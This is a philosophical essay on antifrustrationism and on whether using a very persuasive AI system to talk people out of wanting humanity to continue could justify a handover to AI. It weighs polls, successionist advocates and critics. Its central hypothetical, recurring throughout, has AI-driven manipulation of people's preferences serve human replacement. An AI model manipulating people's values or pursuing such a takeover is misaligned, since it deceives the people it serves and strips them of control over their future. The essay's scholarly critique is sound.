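# Removing the wish that humanity continue before a handover to AI: antifrustrationism, adaptive preferences and manipulation

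## The wish that humanity continue and the idea of a handover to AI

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence, a handover is the replacement of humanity by AI systems, with no later human generations. Some computer scientists and technologists would welcome one. Judging by surveys, most people would call the end of humanity bad, which seems to be an obstacle to any handover meant to respect what people want. Antifrustrationism, the philosopher Christoph Fehige's view in ethics, seems to offer a way around this obstacle. It holds that a frustrated preference is bad and a satisfied one is exactly as good as no preference at all. This seems to imply that getting people to stop wanting humanity to continue would be as good as continuing it.

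Suppose that a billion people are alive and 700 million of them want there to be human beings after they are gone. A group of planners is ready to hand the world over to AI systems. The plan would kill nobody. Everyone now alive would live out a full and comfortable life, but nobody would have any more children. The planners can fulfil the wish by dropping the plan, override it by going ahead anyway, or remove it before they begin, say through years of patient conversation between each person and a very persuasive AI system. Overriding the wish would leave 700 million people without something they wanted, while removing it would, at least on the face of it, leave nobody in that position. Many people will still feel that removing the wish is no better than overriding it, and some will think it worse. Whether they are right depends on what makes an unfulfilled wish bad.

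### Preferences and the desire theory of welfare

A preference here is an attitude in favour of something being the case, and "desire" and "wish" mean the same thing. A preference is satisfied if what the person wants is the case and frustrated if it is not. Neither "satisfied" nor "frustrated" refers to a feeling. If a woman wants her missing brother to be alive and he is living in another country, her preference is satisfied, even if she never hears of it and mourns him until she dies. Conversely, if the planners lied to everybody and promised that human children would be born later in some distant colony, 700 million people would be contented although their preferences were frustrated.

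The continuation wish is a living person's preference that human beings exist in the future. Nobody who holds it will live to see most of that future, so whether it came true can't be judged by whether they feel satisfied. Removing a preference means causing someone to stop having it without satisfying it, whether the means are honest or dishonest. Argument, drugs and slow habituation could all do this.

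These distinctions matter because of the desire theory of welfare, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied and badly to the extent that they are frustrated. Hedonists instead count only pleasant and unpleasant experience, and defenders of objective lists think that things like knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them. The desire theory is attractive because it explains why such different lives can be good for different people and how a deception can be bad for someone who never finds out. Its defenders usually refine it, for example by counting only what people want for its own sake, or what they would want if they knew the facts.

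The theory's scope is harder to settle. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease. You want the stranger to be cured, but you part and forget the meeting. Much later the stranger recovers. If every satisfied desire counts, the recovery has made your life go better, which Parfit found hard to believe. One repair is to count only desires about one's own life, but then a bare wish that the species survive may have nothing to do with the wisher's welfare. If so, overriding that wish would not harm the 700 million, so removing it would not spare them anything. A father's wish that his children's lives go well after his death could still count, and so could a scholar's wish that her life's work not come to nothing. Whether the wish that humanity continue counts therefore depends on what exactly people want when they have it.

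### Descendants, traditions or the species

People who wish that humanity continue may want different things. A grandmother may want her grandchildren to have grandchildren. A choir director may want people to be singing plainsong in five hundred years, and not much mind whose descendants they are. Someone with no children and no such project may simply think it would be terrible if there were no more people. The planned handover frustrates the first and third wishes outright. The choir director's case is less clear, because AI systems could keep the manuscripts and perform the music, perhaps very well. Whether that would satisfy the wish depends on whether the director cares about the music itself or about people singing it.

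The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler has given the fullest account of why people care whether humanity continues. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "the afterlife" means the survival of other people after one's own death, Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live a normal span but that the earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In a variation taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile, so all those alive can live out their lives but nobody comes after them. This is like the planners' handover, but without the AI. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare recounts that people in James's version lose interest even in food, sex, art and nature, and sink into "lassitude, depression, ill-defined malaise". Scheffler conjectures that something like this would really happen. Cancer research would lose its point early,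 since most of its benefits are decades away, but he expected people to lose confidence in activities with no obvious link to the future as well.

If the conjecture is right, the wish that humanity continue is closely connected to much else that people care about. Planners who removed only that wish might leave researchers and composers demoralised. To prevent that, they would also have to change how people value their work.

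But philosophers have disputed this psychological conjecture. Everyone who thinks about the matter already knows that humanity will end at some point, and most get on with their lives. People facing a childless future might also change what they value rather than stop valuing things.

Scheffler's later book, *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), relies less on the thought experiment. It lists reasons of love, interest, value and reciprocity for caring about those who come after us, all of which grow out of attachments people already have. On Scheffler's account, these reasons support a fairly specific desire that the chain of generations should go on and that our successors should be able to flourish, rather than a general concern for total future welfare. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher who works on population ethics, complained in a review that Scheffler only reports that future generations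 do matter to us, when the question was whether they should.

Greaves's complaint gives some support to the planners' plan. Scheffler conceded that without our existing attachments it is unclear how much reason we would have to care about humanity's survival. The plan targets those attachments. If our reasons depend entirely on them, people who had lost the wish would not be mistaken in not caring. Scheffler could reply that valuing something includes believing that it is valuable, and that a belief can be true after everyone has stopped holding it. But then the reason to care comes from humanity's value, and the wish is only a response to that value.

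### How many people hold the wish

The best recent evidence comes from psychologists. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked three online samples whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, good or neither.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 185 people | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
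| China, 143 people | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, 251 people | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

The results from the two countries are strikingly similar, though the samples are small and came from commercial online panels. In an earlier American survey, reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a higher share of people called extinction bad (143 of 183, or 78%). That survey offered only "bad" and "not bad" as answers, which may explain some of the difference.

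These figures give a rough estimate of how many people wish for humanity to continue, because calling an outcome bad is close to, though not quite the same as, wanting it not to happen. By that estimate, about two thirds of people have the wish, and the remaining third or so may have no such wish to fulfil or remove.

Some of the reasons for thinking extinction bad that participants in the study by Coleman and colleagues endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The loss of progress sounds like the choir director's concern on a larger scale. The pain of those who die is no reason to want later generations, and a painless handover would remove it. Most participants pictured a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. They thought a painless extinction would be less bad, but on average still bad, so the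 wish that humanity continue does not seem to be only a fear of dying horribly.

The wish that humanity continue doesn't seem to be very urgent either. In one American sample asked about extinction by itself, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. The other American sample, asked to rank eight issues, put it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. That ranking may partly reflect how likely people think extinction is rather than how much they would mind it. Still, the wish may be widely held without being strong, which matters when weighing it against other preferences.

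None of these questions mentioned replacement by AI, and polls about AI have tended to ask about danger and control instead. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) asked 1,509 American adults how concerned they were about "AI dominating humans". About 41% were very or extremely concerned, 28% somewhat, and 25% not at all. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) polled 2,000 American adults and found that a majority opposed developing human-level AI until someone can prove it safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its framing deserves some caution. A person could fear domination but accept a gentle, consensual succession, or object to such a succession without fearing domination. How people would respond to the planners' actual offer is therefore an open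 question.

### Who favours a handover and who rejects one

The idea is older than current AI systems. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" and described them as "ourselves in more potent form". But calling a machine the grandmother's descendant does not mean that a handover gives her what she wanted, because she wanted grandchildren. If she comes to accept the machine as a descendant, her wish has changed.

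Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, makes a similar comparison. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces a Wall Street Journal interview in which Sutton asked whether parents would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". He has also taken a more conditional view. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary hostile to the idea of a handover to AI, Sutton said that human extinction would be OK if humanity really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. He has also called succession inevitable, but that doesn't show that it would be good.

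Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has turned the idea into something like a movement. On his podcast, The Trajectory, he asks researchers and policy people how to define and create a "worthy successor" to humanity. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the subject in New York, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he argued there that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, that humanity is only carrying it for now, and that a better carrier should take over if there is one.

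Not everyone in the room wanted a full handover. Some were transhumanists, who hope that people will live on in a heavily altered form. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI, but conceded that only a select group would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it was fine if humans did not survive, because AI systems had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. That would be a weak reply to the choir director, because learning from a tradition falls far short of carrying it on.

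Utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible whoever has it, can reach a similar position. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have argued that a world populated by digital minds with a huge capacity for wellbeing could contain far more of it than the present one. They describe a compromise in which such minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get the rest. Humans would still exist, so this is not a handover as defined here. It is hard to say how common any of these views are among AI developers. The Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch estimates that about 10% of AI professionals accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and another 5% because they expect it to be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and AI Frontiers cites them in an argument against utilitarian influence.

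These arguments all depend on how conscious, intelligent or happy the successor will be. They contain much less about the people who do not want to be succeeded. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay mainly about why such ideas spread, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that their advocates tend to avoid asking whether a replacement should go ahead if living people do not agree to it. He thinks that most people want their children to inherit the future, that the main routes to a handover are force and trickery, and that neither would make it right. He allows that a much wiser humanity might choose succession after long reflection, but thinks present-day humanity is in no position to do so.

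Many others oppose a handover. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a joint statement by a wide coalition, describes those who would alter or replace humanity as "an influential fringe". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the New York Times in November 2026 that letting AI take charge would be a "terrible idea", and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, agrees. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reported that Altman added that people in Silicon Valley increasingly contemplate or advocate letting AI take charge in their conversations.

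On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future", and they want every leading laboratory to make the same commitment. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and loosen them as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) pointed out in the Next Web article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that laboratories comply.

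However, human control and human continuation are each possible without the other. AI systems could govern a world full of people, which would break Altman and Brockman's commitment but satisfy the wish that humanity continue. People in full control of their future could also vote to be the last generation, and the planners would probably win that vote if they had removed the wish beforehand.

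## Antifrustrationism: why having no desire is rated as highly as a fulfilled one

The planners' scheme depends on how having no wish compares with having one that comes true. Most desire theorists think the fulfilled wish is better, but antifrustrationists rate the two equally.

### The thesis and its scoring rule

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, assumes that how good or bad a world is depends only on which preferences it contains and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference and not having that preference at all are "equally good". The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on reducing future suffering, quotes his summary on its research agenda page *Antifrustrationism*: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences".

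The argument starts from a strong assumption. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, the volume that contains the chapter, share the belief that "morality is all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences", and concede that some people now find it unsound and old-fashioned. Someone who thinks music is good whether or not anybody wants it could accept what Fehige says about preferences and still think a world without the choir director's plainsong is worse. The thesis also assumes that other things are equal, so it leaves out the side benefits a new wish can have, such as being fun or getting a lonely man out of the house.

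Nearly every desire theorist accepts that a satisfied preference is better than a frustrated one. Combined with the thesis that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as none, this implies that a frustrated preference is worse than none. Heathwood reports in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most or all desire theorists also think satisfaction is better, and frustration worse, the stronger the desire. If s is the strength of a preference, this gives the following scores, shown alongside those of the symmetric view.

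| A preference of strength s | Antifrustrationism | Symmetric view |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0 | +s |
| Frustrated | −s | −s |
| Absent | 0 | 0 |

The two rules rank options differently less often than the table suggests. Let T be the combined strength of all the preferences in a world and F the combined strength of the frustrated ones. The satisfied ones add up to T − F, so the symmetric score is (T − F) − F, or T − 2F. The antifrustrationist score is just −F. If T is the same in every option, both rules rank the options in the same order, from smallest F to largest. Both therefore rank fulfilling the wish that humanity continue above overriding it, as long as people have the wish either way and nothing else changes. The rankings can differ only when the options differ in which preferences exist.

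A view can also fall between the two rules, counting satisfaction for something but frustration for more. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, a paper written for the journal *Ethics*, mentions a pessimist who thinks frustration matters five times as much. Suppose a man has a hundred satisfied desires of strength 1 and one frustrated desire of strength 10. He scores 90 on the symmetric view, 50 on the pessimist's and −10 on Fehige's. The pessimist still allows that enough satisfied desires can make up for any frustrated one, whereas on Fehige's view no number of them can, and the best possible score is zero.

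Antifrustrationism differs from the aim of minimising suffering because frustration is not a feeling. It also differs from tranquilism, the view that an experience falls short only when it includes a felt craving for something to change. A wish about the year 2500 can be frustrated without anyone feeling such a craving.

### Kate's tree, Parfit's drug and Singer's ledger

In Fehige's best-known example, someone paints the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red, then gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Her wish is satisfied from the moment she has it. Fehige asks whether anyone has done her a favour, and expects the answer no. The symmetric view implies that Kate has gained, and that she would have gained more if the pill had made her wish stronger.

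The example works because Kate gets no pleasure from the tree and need not even know its colour. Heathwood has a more appealing case on the other side, in which introducing a friend to a hobby or a dish that they come to love does seem to benefit them. But the friend enjoys the dish, and probably wanted to enjoy their meals before they tasted it. Without the enjoyment and any earlier wish that it fulfils, the case looks a lot like Kate's tree. That seems to me the right way to read the two cases, though a symmetric theorist could reply that the tree seems worthless only because wanting it red is so pointless.

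Derek Parfit's example, from *Reasons and Persons*, is harder to dismiss as whimsical because people really have such desires. Somebody injects you with an addictive drug. From then on you wake each morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which you can satisfy at once because you have an ample supply. The drug gives you no pleasure, and the desire is not painful unless it goes unmet for a while. If each morning's desire has a strength of 10, thirty years of satisfying it adds about 110,000 to your symmetric score, which more than makes up for a failed career that subtracted 50,000. On Fehige's rule the addiction adds nothing, and a single morning without the drug would make it a net loss.

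Parfit instead concluded from the case that a desire theory should be based on what people want for their lives as a whole, and most people would not want a life with the addiction in it. The example is therefore a reason not to add up every satisfied desire, but antifrustrationism is only one way to avoid doing that.

Fehige's view is also attractive because it explains the case where Kate takes the pill before the tree is painted. If she already has her wish and the tree is still green, painting it seems to help her, however silly the wish. Peter Singer suggested picturing this as a moral ledger, in which creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit and satisfying it cancels the debit without adding a credit. Kate starts at 0, falls to −s when she takes the pill and returns to 0 when the tree is painted, so the painting helps her even though the pill and the painting together leave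 her no better or worse off.

The ledger illustrates antifrustrationism well but gives little reason to accept it. Someone who holds the symmetric view will ask why the ledger has no column for credits, and nothing in the illustration explains that. A persuasive case has to come from the examples of Kate and the addict, or from an argument about what preferences give us reason to do.

### The argument from rational choice

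Fehige also appeals to rationality. Michael St. Jules, who has written several essays on such asymmetries, reconstructs the argument by asking which choices a single preference would make irrational, all else equal.

If Kate wants the tree to be red and the choice is between painting it and leaving it green, leaving it green is irrational. But if the choice is between her having this wish and never acquiring it, the wish gives no ground for calling either option irrational, because wanting a red tree has no bearing on whether she should have that want. And if she never acquires the wish, there is no wish by which to fault the choice. An outcome with the preference is therefore open to this sort of criticism whenever the preference could have been better satisfied, while an outcome without it never is.

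To turn this into a ranking, St. Jules compares three outcomes that are otherwise identical:

- A: the preference exists and is fully satisfied.
- B: the preference exists and is not fully satisfied.
- C: the preference does not exist.

When all three options are available, choosing B is wrong because one could have chosen A instead. Choosing A or C is permissible. St. Jules then assumes that any permissible option is better than any impermissible one, and that the ranking of two options does not depend on what else is available. It follows that C is better than B even when A is unavailable. In other words, a preference that will not be fully satisfied is worse than no preference. This is the antifrustrationist half of the table, which the symmetric view also accepts.

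The argument depends heavily on the second assumption. B was impermissible only because A was available, and when the choice is just between B and C, neither is irrational under the original test. A critic could accept everything about Kate and deny that the verdict still applies when A is missing. Critics have also complained that the reasoning sets the zero point at full satisfaction from the start, and so assumes the asymmetry it is meant to establish. I doubt this is quite fair to St. Jules, since the claim that a preference gives no reason for its own existence is plausible before anyone assigns scores. He supports it by comparing preferences with promises, since a promise gives us a reason to keep it but no reason to make it.

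A more serious problem is that the argument shows only that neither A nor C is open to criticism, not that they are equally good. Handfield (2011) argues in *Absent Desires* that having a satisfied desire and not having the desire are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal either. If Kate's satisfied wish were exactly as good as no wish, then the satisfied wish plus a free cup of coffee would be better than no wish. If the two are incommensurate, neither may be better even with the coffee added.

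Incommensurability raises a problem that the philosopher John Broome called greedy neutrality. When a change that is neither better nor worse comes with a loss, the two together may also count as neither better nor worse. Handfield argues that his view avoids this problem. If he is right, anyone who substitutes "no wish" for "fulfilled wish" in a calculation is relying on a precise equality that the argument from rational choice has not established.

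Another of St. Jules's arguments bears more directly on whether a theory of preferences respects the people who have them. It concerns a woman whose only preference, of strength 4, is to keep living in her village. She could stay, or someone could move her to the city and give her a new preference of strength 10 for city life, which she would satisfy. The symmetric score is 4 if she stays and 6 if she moves, because the new preference outweighs the frustrated old one. Fehige's scores are 0 and −4. On his view, new satisfied preferences can never make up for the loss of what someone already wanted.

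In the reverse case, the only way to fulfil her wish to stay would also give her a new preference of strength 6 that she could not satisfy. Under Fehige's rule, it is then better to frustrate the old wish, which counts as a frustration of 4, than to create the new frustration of 6. St. Jules doesn't think this overrides her in the same way, because the rejected option would have contained a real frustrated preference of hers. That seems right to me, but it means that antifrustrationism protects existing preferences less than the first case might suggest.

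### From one preference to many people

So far, each score has covered only one person. The title of Fehige's chapter suggests a way to compare outcomes for many people. In economics, a Pareto principle holds that one option is better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. This is more cautious than adding up everyone's frustration and choosing the option with the smallest total, because it does not trade one person's gain against another's loss.

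Extending such a principle to possible people means including those who would exist in only one of the options. Antifrustrationism makes this easy because someone who never exists has no preferences, and so has no frustrated ones and scores 0. One option then beats another if at least one actual or possible person has less frustration in it and nobody has more.

For example, a woman's wish for a child might have a strength of 10, and the child might have an excellent life apart from one frustrated wish of strength 1. Under antifrustrationism, if she doesn't have the child, she scores −10 and the child scores 0. If she does, she scores 0 and the child scores −1. Adding up the frustrations favours having the child, by 10 to 1. The Pareto principle favours neither option, because each is worse for either the woman or the child. If nobody wanted the child, both the sum and the Pareto principle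 would count against having it.

The principle therefore avoids much of the arithmetic that many people find objectionable, but it gives no answer for most real choices, because almost any large decision leaves someone with more frustration than they would otherwise have had. It also relies on the idea that never existing can be better for a person than existing. Many philosophers find this hard to make sense of, since if the person never exists, there is no one for it to be better for. An antifrustrationist can avoid that problem by comparing worlds only by their total frustration, but would then have to defend the trade-offs between people.

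### A perfect life and no life at all

The table leads directly to the objection that troubles most readers. A person who gets everything they ever want scores 0, the same as someone who never exists, and even one frustrated wish makes their score negative. A woman could live to ninety in good health, among people she loves, doing work she is proud of, and have only one frustrated wish, that her tulips had not died one year. On this view, it would still have been better for her never to have existed.

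Fehige recognises and accepts this consequence of his view. David Benatar, who argues in *Better Never to Have Been* that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts it too. Most people will think that a theory with this result has gone wrong somewhere. The cases that made the theory attractive give some support to that suspicion. Someone can think that Kate's pill did her no favour without being gloomy about life, so it would be surprising if the example committed them to a gloomy view.

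Defenders can soften the conclusion by distinguishing a life that was not worth starting from one that isn't worth continuing. The woman with the tulips wants to see her friends and finish her work, and killing her would frustrate those wishes. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, an essay about the philosopher William MacAskill's case for creating happy people, makes the same distinction about children. A world where they have happy futures may well be better, or less bad, than one that thwarts the interests they already have, but it doesn't follow that creating those interests improved the world.

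This reply works well for adults with plans, but less well for a newborn baby, who has no wishes about next year. If the baby lives, it will acquire many wishes, some of which will be frustrated, and a painless death would prevent that frustration. On Fehige's scores, such a death therefore looks better for the baby than living, and is bad chiefly because the parents and others want the child to live. Their wishes are usually a very strong reason against the death, but hardly the main thing wrong with it. The symmetric view handles this case more easily because it can count the satisfied wishes the child would have had.

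Other criticism comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists eight critical works and picks out those by Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg, Sven Danielsson and Nils Holtug as the most interesting. Ryberg's article is about the repugnant conclusion, Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with very good lives. Holtug's is about whether coming into existence can have value for a person.

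Fehige's view attracts attention in this field because it blocks the repugnant conclusion. Suppose a million people each have 95 points of satisfied preferences and 5 of frustrated ones, while a hundred million others each have 51 satisfied and 50 frustrated. Symmetric scoring, which subtracts frustrated points from satisfied ones, gives the smaller population 90 million and the larger 100 million, so the larger ranks higher even though its members have barely more satisfaction than frustration. Fehige counts only the frustrated points, which gives −5 million and −5 billion. The smaller population then ranks higher, but an empty world, at 0, ranks above both.

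Adding up frustrations also has a result that seems to me worse than the one it blocks. Suppose one world contains ten people in lives of torment, each with a score of −10,000, and another contains a million people who have everything they want except for one trivial wish of strength 1. The totals are −100,000 and −1,000,000, so the world of torment ranks higher. Fehige avoids this ranking by using a Pareto principle. The ten would be better off if the million existed in their place, and the million would, on his scores, be very slightly better off if the ten did, so the principle ranks neither world above the other. Fehige therefore doesn't have to recommend the torment, but he can't use the principle to say that it is worse.

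### People who want nothing

People may want very little because they are content or because they are ill. Tully argues in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires* that missing desires are a problem for every version of the desire theory, and that attempts to repair the theory either fail or run into other objections. A severely depressed man may have stopped wanting food, company or work, so he has few desires left to be frustrated. The symmetric view gives him a score near 0, which at least puts him below someone who wants a lot and gets it. Antifrustrationism also gives him a score near 0, but 0 is the highest score possible on that view.

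An antifrustrationist can point out that most depressed people still want things. They want to feel better, or to care about their children as they once did, and depression frustrates those wishes badly. This answers the objection for many real cases, but not for a man so ill that he no longer minds being ill. Fehige can't make the natural claim that this man's life lacks something whether or not he misses it, because Fehige has assumed that only preferences matter. He would have to insist that, apart from any suffering the man wants to end, the man is no worse off than a contented monk with equally few desires.

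*Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* suggests a compromise that would explain why people find some of this plausible and some of it absurd. It holds that desires usually combine two attitudes: attraction, which someone feels towards a film they are looking forward to, and aversion, which they feel towards a trip to the dump. Getting what attracts you is good for you, but missing out on it isn't bad. Getting what you are averse to is bad for you, but avoiding it isn't good.

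The paper's main example is a strong desire not to be covered in ants. If a researcher spills a bucket of ants over someone with this desire, that person is much worse off than if they hadn't cared about ants. But on a morning without ants, they are hardly better off than someone who doesn't care. Fehige's scores look right in this case, but wrong for a man who would love a new computer for Christmas and gets one. On this account, the depressed man's trouble could be that he has lost his attractions, and with them a source of benefit.

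The wish that humanity continue may contain either attitude. A grandmother who loves to imagine her great-great-grandchildren is attracted to a future with people in it. Someone who thinks human extinction would be terrible is averse to a future without them. If the compromise is right, the grandmother is better off with her wish fulfilled than with no such wish, contrary to Fehige, but the averse person is no better off with the wish fulfilled than if they were indifferent. Oddly, if the grandmother's wish were pure attraction, overriding it would deprive her of a benefit without harming her. In practice, she probably also dreads the end of her family.

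### A preference that already exists

Antifrustrationism does not by itself imply that the planners may treat removing a wish as equal to fulfilling it. Fehige compares having a satisfied preference with not having that preference. Kate either acquires a wish that is already satisfied or never acquires it. The 700 million people in the planners' world have had their wish for years, perhaps since childhood, and removing it cannot change that.

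The scoring table has no row for a preference that somebody had and then lost. Such a preference does not clearly belong under "absent", which scores 0, because a world's history includes its past. Fehige and Wessels count preferences that "have existed, or will exist" alongside present ones when they explain which actions raise the question of possible preferences, and St. Jules takes an outcome to be an entire history. In a history where people wanted humanity to continue until an AI system talked them out of it, the preference exists for part of the time. St. Jules's argument does not settle whether the preference is frustrated in that history.

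Singer's ledger also leaves open whether removing a desire cancels its debit. Suppose Kate has taken the pill and the tree is still green. Painting the tree red would cancel the debit by giving her what she wants. An antidote to the pill might also cancel it, or might only stop it from growing, or might leave it in place even though Kate no longer cares about it. The planners' years of patient conversation would likewise remove a desire without fulfilling it, so the planners need a further premise about what a lost preference is worth.

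## The argument for removing the wish before a handover

The premise the planners still need is that losing a wish is as good as never having had it. With that added, Fehige's view yields a short argument:

1. Only frustrated preferences count. A satisfied preference is worth exactly as much as no preference.
2. If people still want humanity to continue, a handover frustrates that wish.
3. If people lose the wish beforehand, the handover has nothing left to frustrate, and the fact that they once had the wish doesn't count against the outcome.
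4. Removing the wish and then carrying out the handover costs nothing else.
5. So removal followed by a handover is at least as good as letting humanity continue.

Premise 4 assumes that the AI successors have no frustrated preferences and that all the other wishes of living people turn out as well as they would have anyway. If both assumptions hold, the conclusion follows. Leaving aside frustrations that are the same in every option, removal followed by a handover scores 0, and on Fehige's view no outcome can score higher.

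The conclusion doesn't depend on premise 2, which only explains why the planners would bother to remove the wish when they could override it. Denying that premise therefore doesn't protect humanity. Some preference theorists, for example, give no weight to what Fehige and Wessels call external preferences, those about whether other people's preferences exist or come true. The wish that there be human beings in the year 2500 seems to be one of these, since human beings have preferences. Ignoring external preferences is a natural way to keep a sadist's wishes out of the calculation. Here it would mean that overriding the wish counts as no loss, so the planners could skip the years of conversation.

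Opponents need a different objection, such as rejecting premise 1 on the grounds that a fulfilled wish is worth more than no wish. Premise 3 is false if a wish held for decades still counts after the person drops it, and doubtful if they dropped it only because the planners had left them no hope of its coming true. Premise 4 is false if people want to keep the wish, because removing it would frustrate that second-order preference. Someone can also accept every premise and still object to manipulation, because the conclusion only ranks outcomes. It takes a further argument to show that the planners may use trickery to reach the better one. Finally, if no AI system can talk hundreds of millions of people out of such a wish, nobody could carry out the removal that the argument supports.

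There is a close parallel in the literature on preference utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that maximises preference satisfaction. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that preferences and facts can be made to match by changing either the facts or the preferences. Changing the preferences can be unobjectionable. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents may do well to interest her in painting. But Zinke also imagines a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and then makes them want, as strongly as possible, whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, someone who has been through the machine will fervently want it to be even.

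Zinke finds it hard to believe that everybody ought to be plugged in, and considers a rule against it, that we should satisfy the preferences people actually have and change them only where satisfying them is impossible. Under that rule the planners would have to drop the plan, because letting humanity continue is possible. However, Zinke doubts that preference satisfaction alone can justify the rule. Its appeal seems to come from respect for autonomy, which has no obvious place in a pure preference theory. Antifrustrationists have the same difficulty, and they need only the first half of the machine, because deleting every unsatisfied preference already gives a perfect score.

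### One example, five policies

Suppose that 100 people want humanity to continue, each with a strength of 10. If it does continue, later generations will have frustrated preferences worth 5,000 in total and satisfied ones worth 20,000. Suppose also that the AI successors have no preferences at all, and that the 100 people's other wishes turn out the same whatever happens.

| Policy | Antifrustrationism | Symmetric view |
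|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues, wish fulfilled | −5,000 | 16,000 |
| Wish removed, but humanity continues anyway | −5,000 | 15,000 |
| Handover with the wish intact | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Wish removed, then handover | 0 | 0 |
| Wish replaced by an equally strong wish for the handover, then handover | 0 | 1,000 |

The 16,000 in the first row is the later generations' 20,000, minus their 5,000, plus 1,000 for the fulfilled wish.

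The first two rows show that, for an antifrustrationist, removing a wish that is going to come true is exactly as good as fulfilling it. If the planners removed the wish, then changed their minds and let humanity continue, they would have done neither good nor harm.

The tie disappears when a handover follows the removal. Removal then scores 0 and continuing scores −5,000, so removal is better. The two would tie only if the human future contained no frustration, and even one later gardener's dead tulips would break the tie. The conclusion that removal is "at least as good" is therefore too weak for any realistic future. If one adds up everybody's frustrations, antifrustrationism implies that fulfilling the wish is worse than removing it. On the symmetric view, by contrast, removal followed by a handover would be better than continuing only if later generations' frustrations totalled more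 than 21,000.

The columns differ mainly because antifrustrationism ignores the 20,000 points of satisfied preferences. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord makes a similar objection to theories that count only suffering. He describes a joyful world without suffering that is about to lose nearly all its happiness, leaving its people with only the pleasures of muzak and potatoes. Someone who cared only about suffering would have no reason to prevent this.

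Fehige's view handles that case better, because the inhabitants presumably want to keep their joys, and losing them would frustrate that want. But if somebody first removed the want, an antifrustrationist would also have to be indifferent between joy and muzak. Similarly, the later generations in the example never come to want anything, so antifrustrationism gives no weight to the good lives they would have had.

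The last row shows a weakness of the symmetric view. Giving people a new wish for the handover and then satisfying it scores 1,000, which is far less than 16,000, but only because the new wish is no stronger than the old one. If the planners could make each of the 100 people want the handover with a strength of 200, the symmetric score would be 20,000 and the handover would be the better option. Antifrustrationism gives the planners no reason to implant a wish, so it protects people from the second half of Zinke's machine, though not from the first. The symmetric view doesn't protect them from either half.

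### When the handover wins with the wish intact

Most of the improvement in these sums comes from the handover itself, which raises the total from −5,000 to −1,000 by preventing the frustrations of later generations. Removing the wish adds the last 1,000. A planner who accepted antifrustrationism and added up frustrations would therefore want to go ahead even if nobody could be persuaded to give up the wish. Continuing would be the better option only if each of the 100 people held the wish with a strength of more than 50.

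The comparison becomes more lopsided with realistic numbers of people. In the planners' world 700 million people have the wish, so at a strength of 10 each, overriding it causes 7 billion units of frustration. Suppose every later human life contains 50 units, which isn't much for eighty years. The lives of 140 million later people would then contain as much frustration as overriding the wish causes. A stable population of a billion people who live to eighty has about 12.5 million births a year, so 140 million people would be born in a little over eleven years.

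The summing version therefore leads to the view that human extinction is a better outcome than human survival, which Roberts (2025) calls antinatalism in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*. Roberts remarks that "surely just a few" theorists accept it. Anyone who finds it incredible has a reason to reject this version of antifrustrationism, regardless of what it implies about removing wishes.

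In a related but much older objection, recounted by Ord, R. N. Smart argued that someone who cared only about minimising suffering would have to support destroying the world, even violently, because this would cause less suffering than everyday life does. Chao (2012) replies in *Negative Average Preference Utilitarianism* that the objection fails against theories that count frustrated preferences, because killing people would frustrate their wishes to go on living, see a concert next week or go on holiday with a friend.

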